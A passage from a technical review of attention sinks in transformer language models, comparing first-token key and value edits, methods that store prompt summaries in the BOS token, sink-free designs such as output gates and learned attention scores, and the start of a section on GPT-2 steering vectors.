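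One of the paper's interventions supports this division. With the massive activations entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could restore the attention sink. Plausibly, without massive activations, the first token passes a sizeable value vector to every later token, which alters their states so that their queries in the next layers no longer match the first token's key. Removing the value vector would prevent this change.

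If LLaMA2 works the same way, zeroing the two massive entries, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, may have helped destroy its sink through the value route. The loss of attention to the first token would then be partly a result of the damage as well as a cause of it.

The paper also proposes an explanation for how gates, extra key and value biases, and normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. But the gate that Qiu and colleagues put on each head's output also removed most of the sink, so a gate's effect probably depends on where it is placed.

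### Removing the key or only the value

Evicting a token from the cache removes both its key and its value. Setting only the value to zero, while leaving the attention weights unchanged, separates their effects. By the formula, removing the key changes a head's output by *a*·(*u* − *v*₀), while zeroing the value changes it by −*a*·*v*₀. When *v*₀ is much shorter than *u*, removing the key should have the larger immediate effect.

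*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* compares these edits in π0.5, a robot-control model that receives camera images and an instruction and plans 50 actions at a time. The experiments focus on its action expert, the part that produces the actions. Each action token can attend to BOS, the images, the instruction and all the other action tokens. BOS has the usual features of a sink. Its value vector is short, and in 12 of the 18 layers it receives more attention than all the image tokens combined and more than all the instruction tokens combined.

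The researchers edited BOS in one of three ways. They removed its key, so that the other tokens shared its attention; set its value to zero with the weights unchanged; or replaced its value with one recorded in a different situation. The table shows how much each edit changed the planned actions in 15 starting situations, and how often the simulated robot succeeded in 250 attempts at kitchen tasks such as opening a drawer.

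| Edit to BOS | Median change in planned actions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Key removed | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value replaced | 0.003 | 107 |

For scale, two unedited plans for the same situation differ by about 0.33 when they start from different random noise. Replacing the value had almost no effect, so it makes little difference which situation the value comes from. Zeroing it changed the plans a lot, so the model does use the constant that BOS supplies. LLaMA2 showed the same pattern: its massive entries could be replaced with average values but not with zeros.

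As the formula predicts, removing the key had a larger immediate effect than zeroing the value. It changed the attention blocks' output by 5.67 on average, compared with 2.96. But removing the key changed the planned actions far less than zeroing the value did, so later layers must have compensated for it better. The size of an edit's effect in one layer is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

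Oddly, the robot did better without the BOS value, by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4). In a second run, zeroing the value raised the number of successes from 114 to 129, a gain of 6.0 points, and halving it raised the number to 128. The reason for these gains is unknown. Removing the key gave a gain of 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The same experiments include a test of over-mixing. Removing the BOS key left the differences among the 50 planned actions at 98.7% of their usual size, and zeroing the BOS value increased them to 138%. When the researchers instead forced each action token to attend evenly to the other action tokens, the differences shrank to 2.4%. Over-mixing can therefore happen in this model, but attention to BOS isn't what prevents it.

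Removing the key is not generally harmless in text models. The closest equivalent, eviction from the cache, raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity about a thousandfold. The robot results come from one version of one model, whose action tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so they depend less on a single early token than the words of a text do.

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied two models that are closer to ordinary language models but also take video and sound. They set only the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on two sets of questions about videos fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. In SALMONN2+, it fell from 56.7% to 51.1% and from 51.7% to 37.8%. Zeroing the ten largest entries lowered accuracy further,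 to as little as 25.9%.

So editing only the key can do real harm in a language model, even though the value is unchanged. The closest evidence from language models on removing only the value is the ICML paper's intervention, in which the sink recovered, but it doesn't show whether the model's predictions recovered too. The robot's higher success rate is no reason to expect the same edit to improve a language model's text.

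## Writing information into the first token

An ordinary BOS token passes nearly the same constant to every later token, whatever the prompt. Those tokens keep attending to it throughout a long answer, while their attention to the instructions or the image tends to fade. Several research groups have therefore tried to store a summary of the prompt in the first token.

### Three ways to insert the prompt

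*SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tries three methods in turn. Each takes features of the prompt, which are token embeddings for text and the vision encoder's output for images. The first method averages these features into a single vector *f*.

The first method overwrote BOS's value vector in the KV cache with *f*, and the model produced meaningless text. Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit must preserve the model's normal computation. The two-route formula suggests a more specific cause: because the edit leaves BOS's key unchanged, later tokens still give BOS their usual weight *a*, and a head's output changes by *a*·(*f* − *v*₀). Massive activations don't reduce this change, because cached values are computed after normalisation.

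Suppose *a* is 0.8, BOS's value has a length of 0.1, and the average value of the other tokens has a length of 1. BOS then normally contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the output, and the text contributes one of length 0.2. If *f* has a length of 1, BOS's contribution rises to 0.8, four times the text's. The head's value matrix also never processed *f*, so the next matrix receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the robot-control model, replacing BOS's value had almost no effect, but the replacement was a real BOS value from another situation.

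The second method helped. It blended *f* into BOS's residual stream after a layer's feed-forward block, changing the state *x* to *αx* + (1 − *α*)*f*. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on M3CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning questions about images. The baseline adds the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

| Blending | Accuracy |
|---|---|
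| None | 43.83% |
| At every layer | 51.02% |
| At every fifth layer | 60.04% |
| At every fifth layer, stronger in later layers | 59.87% |
| At every fifth layer, stronger in earlier layers | 60.69% |

Blending happens before normalisation, so the massive entries still dominate the normalised state that the attention heads receive. With the LLaMA2-7B norms used earlier (3,044 for the first token and 25 for an ordinary one), the old state contributes a norm of 1,522 to an equal blend and *f* contributes 12.5, which is less than 1% as much. The key's direction therefore barely changes, and the attention sink remains.

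Repeated blending shrinks the massive entries. If *α* is 0.9, five blends leave 59% of an entry, but 24 blends leave only 8%, and the middle layers replace little of what is lost. (Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, and in the related Qwen2.5-7B the massive activations form at layer 4.) This may be why blending at every layer did worse. Liu and colleagues give a more general explanation, that it interferes too much with the model's computation.

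The third method, SinkTrack itself, changes what BOS attends to. At every fifth layer, BOS attends to keys and values that the model computes from the prompt features, while all other tokens attend as usual. The model's own value matrix now processes the features, and the attention block adds the result to BOS's residual stream without scaling down the massive entries. From the next layer on, later tokens can use BOS's updated state.

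Liu and colleagues describe this injection as adaptive because BOS can attend more to the relevant features. If the features are averaged into a single vector, BOS has only one vector to attend to, so its query has no effect, just as when BOS attends only to itself. The final version of SinkTrack supplies the full sequence of features. Liu and colleagues dropped the averaging after the gains shrank in longer conversations on QuAC, a set of questions asked in dialogue about a text. The gains held up better without averaging.

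SinkTrack works mainly by changing BOS's value vector. The injection barely changed how much attention BOS received from generated tokens, but it visibly changed the size of BOS's value vector. In Llama-3.1-8B with SinkTrack and a context of over 8,000 tokens, BOS received 56% of the attention from the first generated token and 58% from the 1,024th. The normalisation argument can explain an unchanged key, because the massive entries fix the key's direction. But those entries produce only a short value vector, so a small addition to the residual stream could still change the value noticeably.

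### Letting BOS attend to the whole prompt

BOS Summary, the method of Zhu and colleagues, needs no separate features. It changes one row of the causal mask at one layer while the model processes the prompt. For "The river froze", the mask normally adds these numbers to BOS's four attention scores:

(0, −∞, −∞, −∞)

BOS Summary replaces them with

(0, 0, 0, 0)

In every head of that layer, the output at position 0 changes from BOS's own value to a weighted average of all the values in the prompt. The other rows of the mask stay the same, and the model generates its answer as usual.

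The edit also lets information flow from later prompt tokens to earlier ones, despite the causal mask. "River" still can't attend to "froze", but from the next layer on it can attend to a BOS state that contains some information from "froze". No information can come from the answer, because the model hasn't generated it yet.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether they could identify a prompt from its new BOS state. For each of 500 prompts, they compared this state with every prompt's average token state in the unedited model. At the best layer, the closest match was the right prompt in about 68% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

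The next two tables give scores with step-by-step prompting alone, then with BOS Summary added. MMStar and MMBench test general understanding of images, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image.

| Model | MMStar | M3CoT | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.60 → 61.47 | 62.99 → 65.14 | 84.91 → 85.01 | 83.99 → 85.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.67 → 68.07 | 65.92 → 68.08 | 88.08 → 89.29 | 88.38 → 89.05 |
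| Gemma-3-4B | 50.67 → 52.49 | 49.44 → 51.73 | 82.18 → 82.76 | 85.54 → 86.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.00 → 62.58 | 59.62 → 61.06 | 85.14 → 84.73 | 86.00 → 87.13 |

The text tests cover reading comprehension (RACE), logic (LogiQA), mathematics (MathQA) and QuAC. QuAC scores measure the overlap in words with a reference answer.

| Model | RACE | LogiQA | MathQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.62 → 84.01 | 42.24 → 46.34 | 61.24 → 64.35 | 42.69 → 48.73 |
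| Gemma-3-12B | 86.25 → 86.78 | 58.22 → 60.34 | 70.05 → 77.29 | 57.61 → 58.69 |

Scores rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, which makes a small real benefit likely. Individual gains are less certain because each score averages only three runs. On M3CoT with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain is 2.15 points, with a standard error of about 1.95 calculated from the reported spread.

Some of the larger gains for Llama only make up for harm done by the step-by-step reasoning prompt. When Llama answered directly, it scored 83.31 on RACE and 51.60 on QuAC. With BOS Summary, it scored barely higher on RACE and lower on QuAC.

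Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using 10% of the questions, and tested on the rest. The choice seems to matter little, because accuracy changed little across much of each model's depth. They also fine-tuned three models on two of the text tests with the edit applied. Accuracy was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, though each figure comes from a single run.

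### Why the sink loses attention

The shift of attention from BOS to the prompt ranges from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma models with image input, most of the freed attention goes to the image, whereas in Qwen3-VL most of it goes to the question and instructions.

SinkTrack also adds prompt information to BOS, but it leaves attention to BOS unchanged. Timing could explain the difference from BOS Summary. Experiments by Kiya and colleagues suggest that models with rotary positions identify the first token by its unmixed value in the early layers. If BOS Summary mixes other values into position 0 early enough, the massive activations may never form properly, and the key may lose its usual direction. SinkTrack first acts at layer 5, just after the massive activations appear in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B they appear at layer 7, which leaves more layers where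 BOS Summary could interfere.

An experiment by Yoo and colleagues fits this account. In models that take video and sound, they relaxed the mask for the sink from the layer where the sink first emerges up to the second-to-last layer. The head outputs at the sink stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points in four tests. A direct test would apply BOS Summary at each layer in turn and measure attention to BOS. If the account is right, that attention should drop sharply when BOS Summary is applied at layers up to the one where the massive activations form, and only slightly when it is applied at later layers.

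The lost attention does not by itself explain the better scores. Llama's average score rose by 4.7 points over step-by-step prompting even though its sink lost the least attention, while Qwen3-VL's rose by 1.4 points with the largest loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the summary in BOS may help even where attention hardly changes.

### Two measurements of the same gain

Liu and colleagues report that SinkTrack raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on M3CoT by 22.8 points over step-by-step prompting. Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison and found no gain.

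| Measured by | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompting | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.20% | 44.11% | 66.94% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 47.24% | 62.99% | 62.68% |

The two scores for SinkTrack differ by 4.3 points and the two for step-by-step prompting differ by 18.9, so more than 80% of the disagreement about the gain comes from the baseline. In the second experiment, a prompt alone brought the model to about the level SinkTrack reached.

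The way answers were scored may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues required the same fixed answer format from every method that used step-by-step prompting. SinkTrack aims to fix several failures, including models forgetting the requested answer format after a long chain of reasoning. If the unedited model often reasoned correctly but answered in a format the scoring rejected, an edit that helped it follow the instructions would raise the score a lot without improving its reasoning. Counting the answers rejected for their format in each condition would test this guess.

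For Gemma 3, the two papers roughly agree. Liu and colleagues report gains on M3CoT of 0.05 points for the 4B model and 0.25 for the 12B model. Zhu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.55 and a loss of 1.55. The original paper's large gains are in the Qwen vision models, where the step-by-step baseline was weak. In the 3B version, step-by-step prompting scored 20.69%, while direct answers scored 33.43%.

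A similar problem affects SinkTrack's main result on text. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.83% with SinkTrack, 21.6 points higher than with step-by-step prompting. But the model scored 78.69% when it answered directly without SinkTrack, so the gain over the better baseline is 1.1 points.

The second measurement has its own bias, because Zhu and colleagues tuned the layer for their own method but ran SinkTrack with its published settings. Even so, the 22.8 points can't be used to estimate what the information in BOS adds. On average across four image benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that SinkTrack scored 1.2 points higher than step-by-step prompting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.1 to 2.6 points lower in the other three models.

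### Changing only the amount of attention

An edit can also leave BOS's content alone and change only its share of attention. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, multiply the first token's attention weight *a* by a factor *γ* and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The new weight is

*a*′ = *γa* / (1 − *a* + *γa*)

and every other weight gets divided by the same denominator. This is the key route on its own, with *γ* in place of *e*^(−*δ*). If *a* is 0.8, a factor of 0.6 lowers it to 0.71 and raises every other weight by 47%. A factor of 1.5 raises it to 0.86 and lowers the others by 29%.

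A factor above 1 shrinks the absolute differences between the attention weights on the rest of the text, and a factor below 1 enlarges them. Han and colleagues describe these effects as flattening and sharpening attention, but within one layer the ratios between those weights stay the same, as with any edit at the first position.

The best factor depends on the task. When all heads shared one factor, increasing attention to the first token helped with judging the tone of film reviews, while reducing it helped with yes/no questions about a passage. The effect also varies between heads, so the final method adjusts only some of them, typically 40%. It selects the heads and the factor using 500 labelled examples. The table gives average accuracy without and with ZeroTuning on seven tests of each kind.

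| Model | Classification | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.59 → 71.44 | 58.84 → 61.48 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.10 → 68.19 | 63.10 → 64.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.67 → 71.87 | 60.05 → 62.20 |

The large gains in classification partly reflect poor baselines. On a test with two classes, subjective and objective, the unedited Qwen-2-7B scored 13%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must often have given an answer outside the two options or had a strong bias towards the wrong one. ZeroTuning raised its score to 54.4%, still close to chance. On film reviews, the method corrected more than 80% of the errors the model made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of those it made with high confidence.

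ZeroTuning therefore seems to help a model use information it already contains. A small fine-tuning run on the same 500 examples had a similar effect. On the yes/no questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.2% with fine-tuning, 82.4% with ZeroTuning and 83.6% with both. ZeroTuning can also work without labels. Choosing the factor that made the model's predictions most certain gave an average of 67.0% on five tests, compared with 67.5% with labels and 59.0% without the edit.

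Extreme factors harm the model's output. The model tended to repeat a single answer in a loop when the first token got almost no attention, and it stopped following complex instructions when that token got far too much.

Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version of ZeroTuning with one factor for all heads, chosen from 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. On M3CoT it scored 0.7 points above step-by-step prompting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 6.8 points below it in Qwen3-VL-8B. A factor of 1.0 leaves the model unchanged, so a well-chosen factor should never lower the score that much. Either the small calibration set led to a bad choice or the runs differed in some other way. Differences of a few points between methods in that comparison, including SinkTrack's losses, may therefore be unreliable.

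### Using the sink's key to edit other tokens

To change the ratios between the other tokens' weights as well, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, propose a method called SHRINK, which uses the sink's key as a guide for editing every key the current token can attend to. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the sink's key, each key *k* becomes

*k*′ = *k* − *β*(*k*·*u*)*u*

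where *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared direction to remove. The method applies this edit only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question. The values stay the same.

Suppose keys A and B have components of 3 and 1 along *u*, and each unit adds 1 to a key's score for some query. With *β* at 0.3, A's score falls by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, so A's attention weight relative to B's falls to 55% of what it was. For a query pointing away from *u*, A's relative weight would grow instead.

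The choice of direction is based on an experiment that tested the sink's key and value separately. Zhu and colleagues copied the sink's key to another token near the start of the prompt and blocked attention to the original sink. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention to the receiving token rose from about 0.02% to 3–5%. When they copied the sink's value instead, attention to the receiving token stayed almost the same. This is direct evidence that the key attracts the attention, although the receiving token got far less than a normal sink does.

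On nine image benchmarks, SHRINK raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 55.0% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 60.4% to 63.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The gains were smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.5 points) and Gemma-3-4B (0.8 points). On five of the benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues compared the full edit with editing only the sink's key. In LLaVA-OneVision, the sink-only edit gained 2.4 points and the full edit 3.9. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gains were 0.6 and 1.5 points. In Gemma, the sink-only edit lost 0.3 points while the full edit gained 0.5. Editing the first position alone thus produced more than half of the full edit's improvement in LLaVA-OneVision and none of it in Gemma.

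### Does an unedited sink carry information?

These methods treat the ordinary BOS token as if it held almost no information, but researchers disagree about whether it is empty. One view is that attending to the sink effectively switches a head off, because the sink's value vector is so short. Yoo and colleagues summarise this view before arguing against it. The over-mixing account relies on it, and some researchers have made models smaller by removing heads that attend heavily to the sink.

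The causal mask prevents an unedited BOS token from receiving information from the rest of the prompt, so the token passes on the same constant for every prompt. The dispute is over whether that constant has any function.

Yoo and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested the model on questions about whether sounds and objects occur in a video. Removing a head that gave the sink 76% of its attention raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but removing another that gave it 78% lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. A head can therefore be useful even when most of its attention goes to the sink.

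This doesn't show that the sink's value makes the second head useful. A head that puts 78% of its attention on the sink on average still puts 22% on other tokens, and it may be active for only a few words. For example, Barbero and colleagues' head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. Removing that head would make the model worse even if BOS's value were exactly zero.

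Yoo and colleagues also tested the sink's value more directly, by rotating the head outputs at ordinary tokens towards it without changing their length. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three parts of the video test, and the tokens then attended less to the sink, as if they already contained what it supplies. The full method, OutRo, uses a version of this rotation and also relaxes the mask for the sink at one early layer. It raised the accuracy of the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Omni from 71.60% to 73.78% on the video test, and by 0.2 to 0.9 points on six other benchmarks. It also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems from 76.0% to 77.6%.

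These gains suggest that the direction of the sink's value matters, but most are small, and Yoo and colleagues tuned the strength of the rotation for each model. Deleting the value changed the robot-control model's planned actions a lot, whereas the null-operation view predicts no difference, so the constant does sometimes affect the output.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks label other tokens through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens. The head then adds the sink's value to each token in the group, and later layers can use this shared tag to tell the group apart from other tokens.

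A small task illustrates how this could work. The model must average the numbers that come after a separator, so for the sequence 5, 7, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each number has two entries, the number itself and a tag that starts at −1. The separator's tag entry is a very large negative number, which makes every later token attend almost entirely to the separator. The first layer multiplies this entry by −1 and adds the result to the tags of 2 and 4, which become huge. The mask prevents 5 and 7 from attending to the separator, so their tags stay small. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all numbers with a huge tag and ignores the rest, which produces the average of 2 and 4.

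The proof shows that a transformer with these weights solves the task, but not that every solution needs a sink. Zhang and colleagues examined a real model, Phi-3 Medium, and found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The outputs for later tokens formed two groups depending on which sink the tokens attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17.

They also removed half the weights from Phi-3 Medium with each of three compression methods. One method preserves the simple matrix patterns that produce the sinks, and its advantage on an exam grew as the prompt included more worked examples. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, although the methods differ in other ways that could affect accuracy.

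A sink in the middle of a text can mark a group of tokens because only some tokens attend to it, but a sink at position 0 gives almost every token the same tag. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the older explanations, in which the sink acts as a constant bias or a way to switch heads off, are probably right for the first token, and that tagging describes the sinks that appear later.

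## Models built without a first-token sink

If an edit at position 0 reaches the whole output through the attention sink, the same edit should have less effect in a model without a sink there. Researchers have built such models, mainly to improve training or to find out why sinks form. Their designs provide another way to do a job that the first token does in an ordinary attention head.

That job is to control how much the head contributes, through the factor 1 − *a* in the two-route formula. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* rewrites this factor as

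1 − *a* = σ(*L* − *z*₀)

where *z*₀ is the first token's attention score and *L* is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the text matches the query well, *L* is high and the head contributes more.

### Learned keys and values

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 an extra key and value that belong to no token. The model learns both as ordinary parameters, and every token can attend to them. For comparison, they trained a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned token at the start of every text. All three performed equally well, but only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations.

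Gu and colleagues measured how such additions affect attention. They trained models with about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that placed more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token or on the added key.

| Added to each head | Sink at the added key | Sink at the first token | Massive activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | yes | 3.73 |
| Key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | no | 3.72 |
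| Key, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | no | 3.72 |
| Value only | – | 17.53% | yes | 3.73 |

The added key becomes the sink even when its value is zero, while an added value alone changes almost nothing. The models still depend on having a sink. Removing the learned additions after training made predictions much worse, and the first token did not become the sink in their place.

The added key works as a sink only if its value vector adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues fixed this vector at different lengths. At length 5, 44% of heads had a sink at the added key and 4% had one at the first token. At length 20, 1.5% had a sink at the added key and 26% had one at the first token. A long fixed value adds a large unwanted vector whenever a head attends to it, so training makes the first token the sink again.

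### Weights that need not add up to 1

Gu and colleagues also removed the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. They made each weight the sigmoid of the token's own score, so a head could give every token a weight near zero. The share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so they again added up to 1, the share rose to 30.24%. This is good evidence that the requirement encourages sinks.

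The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the share fell from 45.11% to 2.46% and no massive activations formed. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

This design changes the two-route formula. If *a* is now the first token's own sigmoid weight, an edit changes the head's output by

*a*′·(*v*₀′ − *v*₀) + (*a*′ − *a*)·*v*₀

The average of the other values, *u*, no longer appears, because changing the attention on the first token doesn't change the attention on other tokens. If the first token's value vector is short, a change to its key has almost no effect within the layer.

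### A learned score in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025 with downloadable weights, keep the softmax but add one learned number *b* to each head. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the softmax includes *b* alongside the tokens' scores and assigns it a share of the attention. The head then discards that share without rescaling the other weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Evan Miller's 2023 essay "Attention is off by one", which proposed the same idea with a fixed number instead of a learned one.

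*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result equals ordinary softmax attention multiplied by σ(*L* − *b*), where *L* now includes every token. Suppose the exponentials of the token scores add up to 1 and *e*^*b* is 4. The head's output is then 20% of what ordinary softmax attention would give. If every score rises by 2, the exponentials add up to 7.4 and the output rises to 65%. The learned number has the same role as *z*₀, but editing a token cannot change it.

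In practice, the first token keeps much of its role. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found BOS sinks and massive activations in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. They suggest that the model needs BOS to supply a constant vector because the learned score has no value attached. But Gu and colleagues removed both phenomena by adding a learned key with a value of zero, so that can't be the whole explanation. Their key gets a different score from each query, while gpt-oss uses the same learned score for every query. The models also differ greatly in size, so the cause remains open.

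The Chinese company MiniMax tried the same design in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned score absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so MiniMax left the learned score out of the final design.

### A gate on each head's output

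A gate gives a head a more flexible way to contribute nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiply each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the normalised state of the attending token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that the gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to a null token.

The gate lowers attention to the first token indirectly, because a model trained with it has less need for a sink. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gate leaves the softmax and the causal mask unchanged. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters. The activation figures are the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

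| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

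The last row is the best evidence of what the sink is for. When the gate never falls below 0.5, it can't switch a head off, and the sink returns almost in full.

Two other groups found similar effects. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a gate for each entry in 7-billion-parameter models. This reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202. Gates that were the same for every input left the share of heads with a sink between 41% and 44%. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a gate reduced attention to the first token about thirteenfold in Pythia-2.8B.

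Even 4.8% is more than an ordinary token's share. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would get about 0.75% on average.

### A sink without massive activations

The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token. A change to normalisation had a similar effect in one of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models. This model normalised each block's output, and also normalised the attention input to the queries and keys but not to the values. Its largest activation was 92, but 42.0% of its heads still had a sink.

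*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which replacing the running sum over layers with a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs cut the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9. Attention to the sink rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%.

In a set of small GPT-2 training runs, the first token (BOS) acted as an attention sink without having very large activations. Each layer had a learned vector, "bos_override", that replaced BOS's residual stream after the feed-forward block, so the feed-forward weights no longer had to build the sink's state. The entries of the BOS stream stayed between −3 and 3, whereas the largest entry in the ordinary model is about 3,000. Later tokens still gave BOS a substantial share of their attention.

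A few entries in the learned vectors stand out from the rest, so after normalisation these vectors can resemble a normalised state with massive activations. A head can then compute much the same key from either.

These runs don't show whether the override improves a model. The standard models trained from scratch for comparison broke down after about 8 billion tokens, possibly because of an error in the set-up. In runs that started from the published GPT-2 weights, models with and without the override had similar losses.

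The separation matters for edits because the sink spreads a change in the first token to other tokens, while massive activations make the first token less sensitive to that change. A model that has only the sink should therefore be unusually sensitive to a vector added at position 0. The "bos_override" models are an exception because the next override erases anything added to the BOS stream, so an edit could affect only one attention block unless someone repeated it in every layer.

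### Which current models have these designs

Qiu and colleagues openly released their gated models, which they call the first without an attention sink. But these are research models, and their figures don't measure how strong the sink is in widely used models such as Qwen's own.

MiniMax-M3, released in 2026, has an attention design that still produces the sink. To save computation, the model limits each token to attending to 16 selected blocks of 128 tokens each. Lai and colleagues did not force the model to select the first block, but it learned to do so. They show eight heads in each of two layers, and all of them give the first token a substantial share of their attention.

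The gpt-oss models fall in between. They have a learned score in every head, but they also have a BOS sink, so building in an alternative to the sink doesn't guarantee that the sink is gone. Outsiders can't check closed models for a sink because they can't measure the attention weights.

### What an edit should do in these models

No published experiment appears to have compared the same first-token edit in matched models with and without a sink. Yang and Song's experiment in GPT-OSS does not make this comparison, because that model still has a sink and their edit changed every token.

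*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compares a pair of Pythia-2.8B models by measuring gradients at the first token's value vector, which indicate how much a tiny change there would affect the model's loss. The gate reduced the amplification of these gradients 6.6-fold. This fits the prediction that the effect through the value route shrinks with the attention weight, but the comparison does not test large edits or the key route.

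The two-route formula gives more specific predictions. With an output gate *g*, a head's output is

*g*·(*a*·*v*₀ + (1 − *a*)·*u*)

The gate depends on the reading token's state, so an edit at position 0 can't change it until a later layer. Using Qiu and colleagues' averages as the weights of a typical head, the formula predicts these effects before the gate is applied:

| Edit to the first token | Standard model (*a* = 0.467) | Gated model (*a* = 0.048) |
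|---|---|---|
| Change its value by *d* | Output shifts by 0.467*d* | Output shifts by 0.048*d* |
| Lower its score by 2 | Other weights grow by 68% | Other weights grow by 4% |
| Remove it from the cache | Other weights grow by 88% | Other weights grow by 5% |

Removing the first token from the cache should therefore do much less harm in a gated model. Zeroing that token's largest entries, which made LLaMA2-13B collapse, should also do less harm because the sink that depended on such entries is mostly gone.

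The gate may not reduce the effect of a steering vector added to the first token's residual stream. It cut attention to the first token by a factor of 9.7, but it also cut the largest activation by a factor of 11. If the length of the first token's stream shrinks in proportion, the vector becomes larger relative to the stream. This offsets the loss of attention, so the vector shifts later tokens about as much as before. With the gate on the values, the same estimate gives an effect about five times as large as in the standard model. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over layers, and because the largest activation in a gated model may belong to another token.

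None of these designs prevents later tokens from attending to the first words of a prompt. In the pilot that tested new attention mechanisms, models had to recall information from texts of 768 tokens. For information in the first quarter of the text, accuracy was 20.6% without a gate and 35.7% with one. For the last quarter, it was about 36% with or without the gate. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on retrieval from long texts and the ungated model scored 31.7. Editing an informative word near the start of a prompt should therefore still change a gated model's answer, because later tokens attend to that word for its content.

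## Adding steering vectors at the front of a prompt in GPT-2

Researchers developed two methods on GPT-2 for steering a model from the front of a prompt. One trains a vector and adds it to the BOS token at position 0. The other, activation addition, computes its vector from two short prompts. In its usual form, it edits the words just after the BOS token and leaves the BOS token unchanged.

### Training a vector to produce one sentence

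Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that make GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. They used the smallest version, which has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token. For each sentence they started with a random vector *z*, added it to the model's states, and adjusted it over up to 500 steps to make the sentence more probable. The model's own weights stayed fixed. For a sentence of tokens *x*₁ to *x*_*T*, the training maximises

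log *p*(*x*₁ | *z*) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log *p*(*x*_*T* | *x*₁, …, *x*_*T*−1, *z*)

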